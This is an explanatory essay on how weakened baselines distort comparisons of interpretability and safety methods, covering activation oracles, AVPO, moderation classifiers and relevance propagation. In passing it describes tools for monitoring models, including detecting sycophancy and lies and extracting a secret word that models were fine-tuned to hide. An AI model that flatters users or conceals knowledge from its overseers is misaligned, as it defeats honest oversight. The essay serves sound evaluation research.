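# Handicapped baselines in comparisons of interpretability and safety methods

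## What a comparison between methods measures, and how a baseline gets weakened

Machine learning researchers usually evaluate a new method by running it and one or more existing methods on the same task and comparing the scores. The existing methods are the baselines against which readers judge the new method's score. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, relies on such comparisons. So does much of AI safety research, where the methods aim to detect, prevent or remove unwanted behaviour in AI systems.

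A baseline often cannot run in a new experiment without changes. Its designers built it for certain inputs, a type of model, a task and a procedure (its native setting), and the new experiment may differ in any of these. Any change that lets the method run outside its native setting is an adaptation. Adaptations can lower the baseline's score, which makes the new method look better.

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes for one token at one layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained to represent each activation using a few features from a large learned set, in the hope that single features will match concepts a person can recognise. Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs, for instance by adding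 a vector associated with politeness. Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses and training does not learn, such as the learning rate (roughly, how much each training step changes the network) or the strength of a steering vector. The tuning budget is the number of configurations someone tries, or the amount of compute they use, to find good hyperparameters.

A method's setup can determine whether it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Kissane and co-workers that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lack a good feature for the refusal of harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text have one. An experimenter who used an off-the-shelf general-text SAE as a baseline for detecting refusals would probably get a poor score, and a reader could easily take that score as evidence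 against SAEs in general.

### Why papers run baselines, and who runs them

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2025), in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, calls it a common mistake to show only that a technique gets "decent" results. Such results support the weak claim that the method works at all. Most readers want to know whether it is worth using, which means it has to beat whatever they would otherwise have used. Nanda thinks researchers are especially likely to omit strong baselines in mechanistic interpretability (the branch that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms), because the field also needs qualitative evidence and they can focus on that and neglect systematic comparison.

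In their review, Sharkey and colleagues rank ways of validating an interpretability result. Their highest standard requires "fair comparisons against relevant baselines on real-world tasks", without cherry-picking. They worry that if methods never have to compete with the alternatives, researchers may end up developing ones that work only on simple tasks and in the best case. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) find that many papers still lack rigorous comparisons. They argue that an interpretability method should outperform prompting (instructing the model in words) and fine-tuning (training it further on examples of the wanted behaviour).

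Fair comparison is difficult even for diligent researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that researchers optimise different interpretability methods for different objectives. They compare SAE variants by how well they reconstruct activations and how few features they use, and methods for finding circuits (the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour) by faithfulness or computing cost. To put two methods with different objectives in one table, someone has to move at least one of them away from its own objective, and how to do that fairly is still an open question.

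The inventor of a new method is usually the one who compares it with existing methods. In *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) observe that most method comparisons appear in papers that introduce a new method, and that the researchers frequently know their own method much better than its competitors. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) write that researchers "must self-certify SOTA" (state of the art).

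*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) surveyed seven journals from 2010 to 2012 for papers on supervised classification, the task of learning to sort items from labelled examples. It found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none of the 43 reported that the new method did worse than the existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and 5 of them found no clear winner. This doesn't prove that the comparisons were unfair, since people rarely write up a method that fails, and journals rarely publish it. But it does mean that a new method's win gives very little information by itself, so the evidence has to come from the size of the win and how the losing methods were run.

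### What the reported gap contains

Suppose a higher score is better. The gap that a paper reports between its new method and a baseline is then the sum of two terms:

reported gap = (new method − best attainable baseline) + (best attainable baseline − baseline as run)

"Best attainable" means the best score the baseline could reach under the real constraints of the setting, meaning the same data, the same access to the model, and the compute a user would have. A table of results shows only the sum of the two terms. The first term is the advantage a reader wants to know about, and the second is the handicap, which reflects how the experimenter treated the baseline.

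Nobody observes the best attainable score directly, but someone can run the baseline again with more care. Take an invented case in which the new method scores 70 and the baseline, as run, scores 60. A second team tunes the baseline properly and gets 67. The reported gap was 10. The best attainable score is at least 67, so the handicap was at least 7 and the true advantage is at most 3. Dividing what the re-run recovered by what the paper reported gives the share of the gap closed:

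share of the gap closed = (re-run baseline − original baseline) / (new method − original baseline) = (67 − 60) / (70 − 60) = 70%

The share exceeds 100% if the re-run baseline beats the new method. If the second team had reached 72, for example, the share would be 120%. The share can also mislead when the original gap is small. With a new method at 61, a baseline at 60 and a re-run at 60.7, it is again 70%, even though the original gap is only one point and may be noise.

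"At least" holds only if the re-run is clean. If the second team tunes the baseline's hyperparameters on the test questions, the 67 is inflated and can't serve as a lower bound. Luck can also inflate the score. Leech and colleagues note that on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the best and worst of ten runs of one model can differ by 10%. A re-run that recovers 7 points on a test like that needs repeating before anyone draws conclusions from it.

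An advantage can also shrink on re-examination when no baseline was handicapped. Researchers develop a method by trial and error on particular data sets, and the method may come to fit those data sets too well. This raises the new method's own score, and so the first term in the formula. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) reports results that mix both effects. It covers pairs of methods for cleaning raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced the newer method of a pair, that method ranked above the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In later papers by researchers who had invented neither method, it ranked higher in 64.3% of 77 comparisons, counting ties as half. Newer methods were still better more often than not, so some of the progress was real.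 These counts don't show how much of the drop came from handicapped baselines and how much from methods fitting their original data sets too well.

Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, tried to separate the reasons new methods look better in the papers that introduce them. They took two pairs of bioinformatics papers and evaluated each paper's method with the data sets, competing methods and scoring rules of the other paper in its pair. Three of the four methods did worse. One of them, SFMEB, a method for finding genes whose activity differs between groups, ranked first in 13 of 15 settings under its own paper's design but last in 17 of 24 under the other's. When the researchers varied the components one at a time, the data sets had the largest effect, and for SFMEB and its counterpart the choice of competing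 methods made no considerable difference. Those two papers shared some competing methods, however, and four methods are a tiny sample. Still, the results are a good reason not to attribute every vanished advantage to a weakened baseline. The clean way to measure a handicap is to re-run only the baseline and keep the data, the scoring and the new method fixed.

### Weak rivals, weakened rivals and limits of scope

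If a paper proposes a new detector for lies told by a language model and its main baseline scores badly, the low score could have quite different causes.

The authors may have chosen a weak baseline, such as a filter that looks for suspicious keywords, when everyone in the field uses a classifier trained on activations. The filter ran as designed, so it isn't handicapped, but the classifier has a higher attainable score and is missing from the table. To catch this, a reader has to apply the formula with the strongest available method as the baseline, which takes knowledge of the field that the paper may not supply.

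Researchers might instead include the activation classifier but give it activations from only one token, where its designers had used the whole answer, because that was easier to fit into their code. The classifier is a strong baseline, but this adaptation weakens it. The difference between its score and the score it could have achieved in the same experiment is a handicap in the full sense, and most disputes in interpretability are about cases like this.

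The third possibility is that the detector is for customers who reach the model over the internet and receive only text. These customers have no access to activations, so they cannot run the activation classifier. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods also need a model's weights and activations, which restricts them to models whose developers release the weights. The classifier's score of zero in this setting reflects its limited scope. Zero is also the best score it could achieve under the real constraints, so the handicap is zero and the new method's advantage for these customers is real.

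To tell the cases apart, one can list every way in which the baseline as run differs from the version in the paper that introduced it, then ask whether someone who seriously wanted to use the method in the new paper's setting would face the same limitation. Customers without access to activations would, but nobody would be limited to one token just because an experimenter's script saved only one. If there are no differences and the baseline still scores poorly, the remaining suspicion is that the authors chose a weak method to compare against.

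One baseline can have both kinds of loss. Suppose a method scores 80 in its native setting. When an input is missing, it could score 50 with the best possible workaround, but it scores 40 with the one the authors used. If the input is unavailable, 30 of the lost points are a limit of scope and 10 are a handicap. If the authors could have supplied the input, all 40 are a handicap.

In practice the line can be hard to draw. One of the methods that Nießl and colleagues studied needs complete patient records, while its counterpart can handle gaps. They left the incomplete data out of the experiment because filling the gaps with guesses might have put the first method at a disadvantage. The inventors of SFMEB, by contrast, included some simulated data with only one sample per group, although two standard tools, edgeR and DESeq2, are explicitly not intended for such data. For these cases they ran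 substitutes. They labeled the results edgeR and DESeq, although in some settings they had not run exactly those methods, and a reader who saw only the results could not have known. Nießl and colleagues add that inventors seldom spell out where their method applies, so even a well-meaning experimenter has to guess.

### How handicaps come about

Leech and colleagues catalogued 44 questionable research practices, meaning bad practices short of outright fraud, with an emphasis on tests of large language models. They use "nerfing" for weakening a baseline, for instance by tuning it less, and "hacking" for choosing favourable conditions, typically after seeing the results. Four of the entries concern baselines directly, and for each they judge whether it could happen by accident.

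| Practice | What the researcher does | Accidental? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline nerfing | Tunes the training settings of the baselines less than those of the new method | Plausibly |
| Runtime nerfing | Puts less effort into the baselines' settings at the time of use, such as the randomness of the output or the number of attempts | Plausibly |
| Prompt nerfing | Puts less work into the baselines' prompts | Plausibly |
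| Baseline hacking | Chooses weak baselines to compare with | No |

Their example of runtime nerfing is the launch of Google's Gemini. On a set of school mathematics problems, Google took the majority answer from 32 attempts by Gemini and compared the result with a GPT-4 Turbo score obtained without majority voting. Their examples of weak baselines include papers that compare machine learning with conventional solvers for the equations of physics, 79% of which used a weak baseline. They also point out that giving every model the identical prompt is not necessarily fair, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, but that letting prompts differ gives the experimenter a new freedom that can be abused. They recommend that researchers tune the baselines and their own method a "similar amount", and concede that it is hard to say what this means in practice.

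The catalogue establishes that these practices occur, but Leech and colleagues say they don't estimate how common the practices are or how much they change results. Their entries on baselines cover tuning and selection. None describes taking an input away from a method or converting the method to another kind of model, and these changes cause much of the trouble with baselines in interpretability.

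Their verdict that nobody chooses a weak baseline by accident seems too strict. Boulesteix and colleagues allow that researchers may leave out the best methods "consciously or subconsciously", and a newcomer may not know which method is best. They also describe how a handicap can arise unintentionally. Researchers tend to accept a disappointing result caused by a programming error when it comes from a rival method, but when it comes from their own, they search for the bug until they find it.

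In *Use Proper Baselines!*, Reiter (2018) describes a doctoral student whose algorithm beat the baseline in several experiments, slightly in the first and hugely in all the others. The baseline in the first experiment was a published result. The student had programmed the other baselines himself, and had carefully tuned his own algorithm but none of them. Because the experiments differed, we can't calculate the size of the handicap, but an advantage that grows when the inventor also implements the baseline is a useful warning sign.

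Reviewers do little to encourage stronger baselines. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt argue that peer review favors technical novelty, and that authors respond by crediting their gains to new components when the gains came from something more mundane, often better hyperparameters. They offer this account of the causes as speculation, and they include their own papers among the offenders. Tuning somebody else's method adds no novelty to a paper and may remove its main result. To show the long-run effect, Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study of search engines by Armstrong and co-authors, which found that papers tended to compare against the same weak baselines, so a long series of published improvements never added up to a meaningful gain.

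## Removing inputs that a method was built to use

A baseline can lose part of its input when an experimenter moves it into a new test. This has happened repeatedly with activation verbalizers, which are models or procedures that describe the content of activations in words. Some verbalizers take the activations of a whole passage and others take a single vector, so anyone who compares them has to decide how much input to give each one.

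### How an Activation Oracle takes in activations

An Activation Oracle is a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, usually those of the model it started as a copy of. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe the procedure:

1. The user runs the target model (the one under study) on some text and saves the activations of K tokens at one layer.
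2. The user writes a prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. The oracle begins to process this prompt. After its second layer, the code adds one saved activation at each placeholder.
4. The oracle's remaining layers process the result, and the oracle answers in words.

The addition in step 3 follows a norm-matched formula. If hᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder i, vᵢ is the saved activation and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, then

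h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

Dividing vᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ gives the added vector the same length as hᵢ. If hᵢ has length 50 and vᵢ has length 400, the code adds a vector of length 50 in the direction of vᵢ. The code therefore adds vectors from different layers, or differences between two models' activations, at a suitable scale.

This design does not fix K. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on a mixture of single activations and longer runs. In the largest part of the training data, where the oracle had to predict nearby text, half the examples had one activation and the rest had up to 50. Oracles were therefore trained to handle a single activation, but the paper suggests the full sequence as a reasonable default because it gave better results on all but one of the tests that compared the two.

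### The measured cost of cutting the input

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) varied K on a task where the oracle had to explain why the target model, Qwen3-8B, was about to backtrack, or drop its current line of reasoning. The original oracle's mean correctness was 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last token's activation, and 2.10 when it was given activations from the last 50 tokens. They also asked Qwen3-8B itself the same question, with the full text and no activations. The oracle matched this text-only baseline at about 20 tokens and beat it at 50.

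So the choice of K decides which method wins. An experimenter who saved activations from only the last token would conclude that reading the text works better than reading the activations, and one who saved them from 50 tokens would conclude the opposite. Bauer and colleagues explain that the relevant information is spread over tens of tokens, and they found that oracles hallucinated less, roughly linearly, as they received more activations. Running the target model produces all of these activations anyway, so there is no practical need to limit the oracle to one token, and doing so handicaps it by at least 0.84 points on this task.

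This result covers one task on one model, and it comes from a team that includes the lead author of the original oracle paper and wants oracles to do well. But the comparison is clean, since only the amount of input changed. The team's test suite, AObench, now gives oracles at least 20 tokens by default.

### One activation for everyone: the AVPO comparison

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, gave every method a single activation, taken from the last token of the text. In their new method, AVPO, an inverter tries to reconstruct the source text from that activation without seeing any question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. They trained the inverter first to imitate source texts and then with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely and the worse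 one less likely.

They compared AVPO with five existing verbalizers. Patchscopes and SelfIE need no training and simply insert an activation into a language model's processing of a prompt. LatentQA is the predecessor of Activation Oracles. UAV, by an overlapping team, uses a trained adapter to translate an activation into a form that another model can read. The test had 1,560 texts of at most 64 tokens, each with one question about its gist and one about a detail. A judge model graded the answers on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after rescaling. These are the overall scores for activations from Llama-3.1-8B:

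| Method | Input it was designed for | Input in this test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One activation, in a prompt with a few worked examples | One activation and a direct question | 0.027 |
| SelfIE | Activations in a prompt that requests a summary | One activation copied to five positions, and a direct question | 0.120 |
| Activation Oracle | One or many activations and a question | One activation and a question | 0.423 |
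| LatentQA | Activations of every token in a stretch of text, and a question | One activation and a question | 0.475 |
| UAV | One activation and a question | One activation and a question | 0.492 |
| AVPO | One activation | One activation | Up to 0.624 |

With Mistral-Small-24B as the source of the activations, the oracle scored 0.496, LatentQA 0.516 and AVPO up to 0.638.

LatentQA arguably lost the most input because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, its inventors trained it only on full sequences. Zhao and colleagues partly compensated by retraining both LatentQA and the oracle on single activations and on questions like those in the test. That is much fairer than giving one vector to a model trained to take fifty, but retraining can't recover information that the last token's activation doesn't contain. The retraining also replaced the oracle's original mixture of about a million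 examples with some 330,000 question-and-answer pairs. The original mixture included the text-prediction task, which had improved the oracles on most of Karvonen and colleagues' tests.

UAV was built to read one activation, so it lost no input. AVPO's lead over UAV (0.132 for the best version of AVPO, 0.116 when both methods use Llama as the reader) therefore can't come from missing tokens. Missing tokens may explain part of AVPO's leads over the oracle (0.201) and LatentQA (0.149).

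The two training-free methods still received an activation, but not their usual prompts. Zhao and colleagues copied the same vector into all five of SelfIE's slots and replaced its request for a summary with the test question. They did much the same to Patchscopes and describe the result as an adaptation rather than an exact reproduction. The 0.027 is therefore the score of a direct-question variant, not of Patchscopes in general.

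Patchscopes is sensitive to how it is set up, as Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They ran it on six sets of factual questions in its default setup, which inserts the activation into each layer of the reading model in turn and counts an item as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. With Llama, it averaged 0.38. In a simplified run with one source layer and one target layer, the average over the same sets was about 0.12. Some of that difference comes from the default setup's generous scoring rather than from a handicap in the simplified run, because a user who doesn't know the answer couldn't tell which output was correct.

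Karvonen and colleagues had also used a reduced version of Patchscopes, which was their own oracle setup without any training. It scored near chance on classification, and they write that this probably reflects the prompt format "rather than fundamental inability". This weakened an older competing method in much the same way as the AVPO comparison later did. They treated other baselines well. For the tests on secrets, they used published results from pipelines that other researchers had optimized by hand for each task.

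### The judge that also supplied the reward

The AVPO comparison has another asymmetry. Qwen3-32B graded every method's answers in the test, and it had also graded the reconstructions during AVPO's training, using the same prompts. Those grades made up 70% of the reward that determined which reconstructions the inverter was trained to produce. The other methods were trained on fixed reference answers, without feedback from the judge. Qwen3-32B also answers the questions for AVPO, while the oracle and LatentQA answer with the smaller model that produced the activations.

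Before preference training, the Llama version of AVPO scored 0.458, below both LatentQA and UAV. Its entire lead appeared during preference training, which optimized the judge's grades. This is consistent with the inverter learning to keep more useful content, but also with it learning the judge's quirks.

Zhao and colleagues checked the judge on 2,000 answers, and its grades had a rank correlation of 0.878 with those of GPT-4.1-mini and 0.881 with those of Llama-3.3-70B. This is good evidence of the judge's general quality but weaker evidence against bias, since two graders can agree on most answers and still disagree on outputs that one of them helped to shape. One side effect was more repetition. For the best inverter on Llama activations, the share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 1.5% to 36.6%.

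Their tests on unfamiliar data are more informative, because other graders did the scoring. On 250 harmful requests, GPT-4.1-mini gave AVPO 0.77 for identifying what the user wanted, against 0.66 for UAV, 0.57 for LatentQA and 0.54 for the oracle. On the main complaint in 250 one-sentence patient summaries, AVPO scored 0.51 and the oracle 0.52. AVPO did worse than its rivals on facts that a simple rule could check. It got the patient's age right to within two years in 27% of cases, against 32% to 39% for the rivals. It got the patient's sex right in 70% of cases, the same as answering with no information, while the rivals got 99% or more. But AVPO invented patient names in only 10% of cases, against 87% or more for the trained rivals.

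Much of AVPO's advantage on the gist of a request remains when the judge changes, but the advantage isn't general. The main test also put AVPO at a disadvantage by scoring refusals as zero. AVPO's best version answered only 89% of the questions, while the trained baselines answered nearly all of them.

### What a fair test would add, and the case for equal inputs

Measuring the handicap would require running the oracle and LatentQA on the activations of all the tokens in the same texts, alongside the one-token versions, and grading the answers with a model that wasn't used to train any of the methods. A curve like the one for backtracking, with scores at 1, 20 and 50 tokens, would be even better. The experiment needn't take much compute. Zhao and colleagues put one training run of the oracle for Llama at 24 GPU-hours, out of about 2,900 for the whole project, though longer inputs would require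 somewhat more.

Nobody has published that test, so the size of the handicap is unknown. The backtracking result is not a substitute for that test because it comes from a different model and task, and from an oracle that nobody had retrained for short inputs.

Zhao and colleagues' choice to give both methods one activation is defensible. If the oracle received 64 activations and AVPO received one, the difference in their scores would reflect both how well each method reads activations and how much information it received. Equal inputs remove the second factor. Full sequences could also make this test too easy, because a verbalizer might recover the text word by word and answer from that (text inversion). Karvonen and colleagues used single activations in two thirds of their classification training examples because many of those tasks become solvable by text inversion when the oracle receives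 the full sequence.

I think the defence works for the claim that AVPO extracts more from a single activation than an oracle does, but not for the broader claim that AVPO is the better tool for finding out what a model is representing. For the first claim, the one-token oracle is the right baseline and isn't handicapped by missing input. But nobody using an oracle to find out what a model is representing would limit it to the last token. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues report gains over "the strongest baseline" without mentioning the one-activation limit, so readers may well take away the broader claim.

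Giving a method less input can also improve its results. In the Taboo test, Karvonen and colleagues used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle did noticeably better when given a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's turn, than when given the whole sequence. For a version trained only on LatentQA's data, accuracy rose from 4.4% to 21.6%. Another test asked which gender a model had learned to assume for its user, and restricting the oracle to the last ten tokens raised accuracy from 97.0% to 99.5%.

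These gains depend on picking the right tokens. An auditor who doesn't already know the secret can't check which position works best, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. The best score that auditor can get is therefore closer to the default input's score than to the score from the best position chosen in hindsight.

The best token position also varies with the task. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied verbalizers that learn by describing an activation in words and then rebuilding it from the description. When they used these to find out what fine-tuning had changed in a model, the most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so a last-token test would have excluded them. The experiments also suggest that unfamiliar input does not always hurt performance. The verbalizers had trained only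 on single activations from one model, yet they recovered the secret word for most Taboo models from the difference between two models' activations.

### A "native" setting that is native in one respect

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which introduced UAV, compared it with the same four older methods. UAV can read activations from a model other than the one doing the reading. The standard oracle and LatentQA don't do this, so the researchers let each of them read its own model's activations. They call this the native setting and point out that it favours the two older methods, because it requires no translation between models.

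For LatentQA in particular, the pairing of models matched the method's original setup, but the amount of input did not, since it was still one activation per question.

The results suggest that the missing tokens don't fully explain the oracle's lower scores. The scores are BERTScores, which compare the meaning of an answer's words with that of a reference answer. On activations from Qwen3-4B, UAV scored 0.344, LatentQA 0.327 and the oracle 0.234. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.379, 0.370 and 0.362. The oracle had lost the same input in both cases, but it trailed UAV by 0.110 on Qwen3-4B and by only 0.017 on Llama-3.1-8B.

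Something else must have contributed to the larger deficit, possibly the training settings. The UAV researchers trained the oracle with ten times the learning rate that Karvonen and colleagues used, and with 1,536 examples per update instead of 16. This may have been harmless, since larger batches often go with higher learning rates. Their LatentQA code mistakenly adjusted the learning rate once per pass through the data instead of after every update, so the rate stayed almost constant. They report this error themselves, and say that their current code lacks the exact launch settings for the LatentQA runs.

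### Whether the task needs activations at all

A text-only control gives a model the source text and the question but no activations. Li and colleagues ran one on their six sets of factual questions, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the text. Llama averaged 0.64 with the text alone. A LatentQA verbalizer reading Llama's activations also averaged 0.64, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. For Ministral, the averages were 0.68 with the text alone, 0.61 with LatentQA and 0.27 with Patchscopes.

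The text-only control measures whether the task can be answered from the text alone. If it can, a verbalizer's correct answer is no evidence that it has found anything in the activations beyond the text. The comparison doesn't show that text-only prompting is the better interpretability method, because only the control was given the text.

Li and colleagues then trained an inverter to rebuild the text from the activations, and had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. With activations from all tokens, this did almost as well as LatentQA on most of the question sets. They meant this as a control to show that a verbalizer could succeed by text inversion. Zhao and colleagues propose nearly the same procedure as a method.

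A language model wrote most of the AVPO test's questions from the source texts, and the judge graded the answers against those texts, so a high score means that much of the text survived in one vector. That is useful to know, but Activation Oracles are mainly meant to find things that the text doesn't contain, such as a secret word or the aim of a model's fine-tuning. The test therefore gave the oracle a task it wasn't mainly built for, as well as less input than it was built to use.

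Karvonen and colleagues ran a test closer to that purpose. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies, gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. A text-only reader could only guess, because the prompt contains none of this information. Oracles for the open models got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for the untrained version, so the signal seems real, though small.

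Bauer and colleagues also trained a stricter control on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they say they are too uncertain about this early run to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held across tasks, oracles would have no advantage for monitoring over a model trained to read the text, and the dispute over how many tokens to give them would matter much less.

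### When the scoring rule discards the signal

Critics of a method can handicap it too. In March 2026 Arya Jakkli, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda published a post titled "Current activation oracles are hard to use". According to Bauer and colleagues, it reported near-chance results on yes/no tasks such as detecting sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Bauer's team, which also includes Nanda, attributes this largely to how the answers were scored. On a yes/no sycophancy task, the team found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83.

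The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a method gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative case, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For an oracle, the score can be the margin by which it favors "Yes" over "No" before it answers.

Suppose three sycophantic transcripts get margins of −1, −2 and −4, and three honest ones get −3, −5 and −6. Every margin is negative, so the oracle answers "No" six times and is right three times, for an accuracy of 0.50. But the sycophantic transcript has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a sycophantic and an honest transcript, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The oracle separates the two groups quite well, and its accuracy is low because the cut-off at zero is in the wrong place.

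Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen models often answered "No" whatever the question was, but the margins still carried information. Accuracy also changed more than AUC when they reworded the question.

Whether the 0.50 reflects a handicap depends on the user. Someone with labelled transcripts can move the cut-off, so accuracy at the default cut-off understates what the oracle can do for them. They can't infer from the AUC of 0.83 alone what accuracy to expect after moving it. Someone who types a question and reads the reply will get "No" nearly every time, so for them 0.50 describes the tool accurately and the post's title is fair.

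The post's other complaints don't depend on the scoring rule. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles hallucinate, that their answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that text inversion makes their successes hard to interpret. Bauer and colleagues accept all three complaints and designed a new training recipe to address the first two. The recipe raised the score on their hallucination tests, where higher is better, from 68.8% to 84.6%. They still write that oracles "hallucinate frequently" and call the capability gains marginal.

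The oracle's measured accuracy also depends on how a user samples its answers, so a critic who takes one answer per question and a supporter who filters for agreement could describe the same oracle very differently. On Taboo, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

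### Written policies as an input

The removed input can also be text. Moderation classifiers decide whether a message breaks a service's rules, and some, including Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read a written policy or a list of harm categories along with the message. An experimenter can weaken such a classifier by leaving out the policy, or by supplying one policy and grading the answers against another.

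Suppose a classifier's policy permits medical information, but a test set labels every mention of drug doses as harmful. When the classifier marks a question about the safe dose of a painkiller as acceptable, it follows its policy correctly, but the test counts an error. Rewriting the policy to match the labels would remove that error without changing the classifier. An operator who deploys the classifier has the policy, so a test that withholds it handicaps the classifier. If a classifier has fixed categories and can't take a new policy as input, the mismatch is a limit of its scope.

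Zhao and colleagues' test on harmful requests contains a small example of the same problem. Each verbalizer had to assign a request to one of ten harm categories, but the question listed only the categories' names, while the judge and the model that labelled most of the requests received the definitions. Some names are hard to interpret without them. "Expert advice", for instance, means unqualified medical, legal or financial advice that could cause harm, and "Government decision-making" covers the manipulation of elections.

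Answers based on the original text, without activations, scored 0.85 on category and 0.99 on what the user wanted. Overlap between the categories may explain part of the gap, and the missing definitions may explain the rest. Running the same test with the definitions in the question would show how much each contributes. Without the definitions, a verbalizer's category score partly reflects how well the answering model guesses what the labels mean.

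## Converting a method to another architecture or unit of analysis

Activation verbalizers lost part of their input when researchers moved them to a new test, but their procedures stayed largely the same. Other methods need more extensive changes because their rules refer to parts that the new network doesn't have. For example, many methods for explaining image classifiers have rules for convolution layers, which slide small filters across an image. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead have attention layers, which turn each token's activation into a weighted mix of activations from several tokens. Researchers who want to run one of these methods on a transformer have to decide how its rules apply to attention.

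A similar decision comes up when two methods work with different units. If one picks out whole components of a network and the other picks out connections between components, comparing them requires converting one method's results into the other's units.

### Relevance propagation on transformers

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to a network's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and co-workers introduced in 2015 for image classifiers, starts from the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At a linear layer, where inputs xᵢ reach neuron j through weights wᵢⱼ, the basic rule is

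Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where R stands for relevance. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a neuron's value of 10, and the neuron has a relevance of 5, the inputs get 3 and 2. The total is still 5. This property is called conservation, and it lets a user read each score as a share of the output.

Early conversions mostly reused the standard LRP rules. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer to find out which attention heads mattered (heads are attention units that work in parallel within a layer). In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), Chefer, Gur and Wolf combined LRP-style relevance with attention weights and gradients. They later found that leaving out the LRP part made the explanations more faithful in some layers, which suggests that the conversion did some harm.

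In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) used Gradient × Input as their naive version. It multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it, and is equivalent to LRP with default rules. They found two places where it breaks conservation.

One is layer normalization, which rescales activations to a standard spread:

yᵢ = (xᵢ − mean) / √(Var + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ali and colleagues proved that the total relevance below this layer is ε / (Var + ε) times the total above it. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth is left. This happens because doubling all the inputs leaves the layer's output almost unchanged, and the Gradient × Input scores add up to the network's response to such scaling. Individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

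The other place is attention, where a head computes yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ. This would be a linear layer if the weights pᵢⱼ were fixed, but the head computes them from the activations x, so x affects the output both directly and through the weights. This adds a term to the total relevance that depends on the covariance between the activations and the scores that set the weights. As a result, some heads get too much relevance and others too little.

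Ali and colleagues fixed both problems by treating the attention weights and the layer normalization divisor as constants when computing the explanation. This does not change the model's predictions. In code, it takes one extra function call in each place, followed by ordinary Gradient × Input.

The faithfulness test for text replaced every word with a placeholder, restored the words in order of relevance score, and recorded how quickly the model's probability for the correct class rose. A better explanation gives a larger area under the resulting curve. For graph models, the test added nodes instead of words. The table gives results for five of the nine data sets. GAE is a gradient-weighted attention method from Chefer, Gur and Wolf.

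| Data set | GAE | Naive LRP | Attention repair only | Normalization repair only | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.821 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.872 | 0.920 | 0.911 | 0.935 | 0.939 |
| Tweets, emotion | 0.675 | 0.652 | 0.675 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| BACE (molecules) | 0.675 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.702 | 0.707 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.426 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.948 |

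Most of the gain comes from the normalization repair. The attention repair on its own even lowers the score slightly on IMDB and BACE.

The choice of LRP version also changes which method wins on three of the nine data sets (the tweets, BACE and a set of emotional dialogues), where GAE beats naive LRP but loses to the repaired version. A paper that used naive LRP as its baseline on BACE would have reported a lead of 0.029 for GAE. The repair improves LRP by 210% of that lead, though the percentage means little because the lead is so small.

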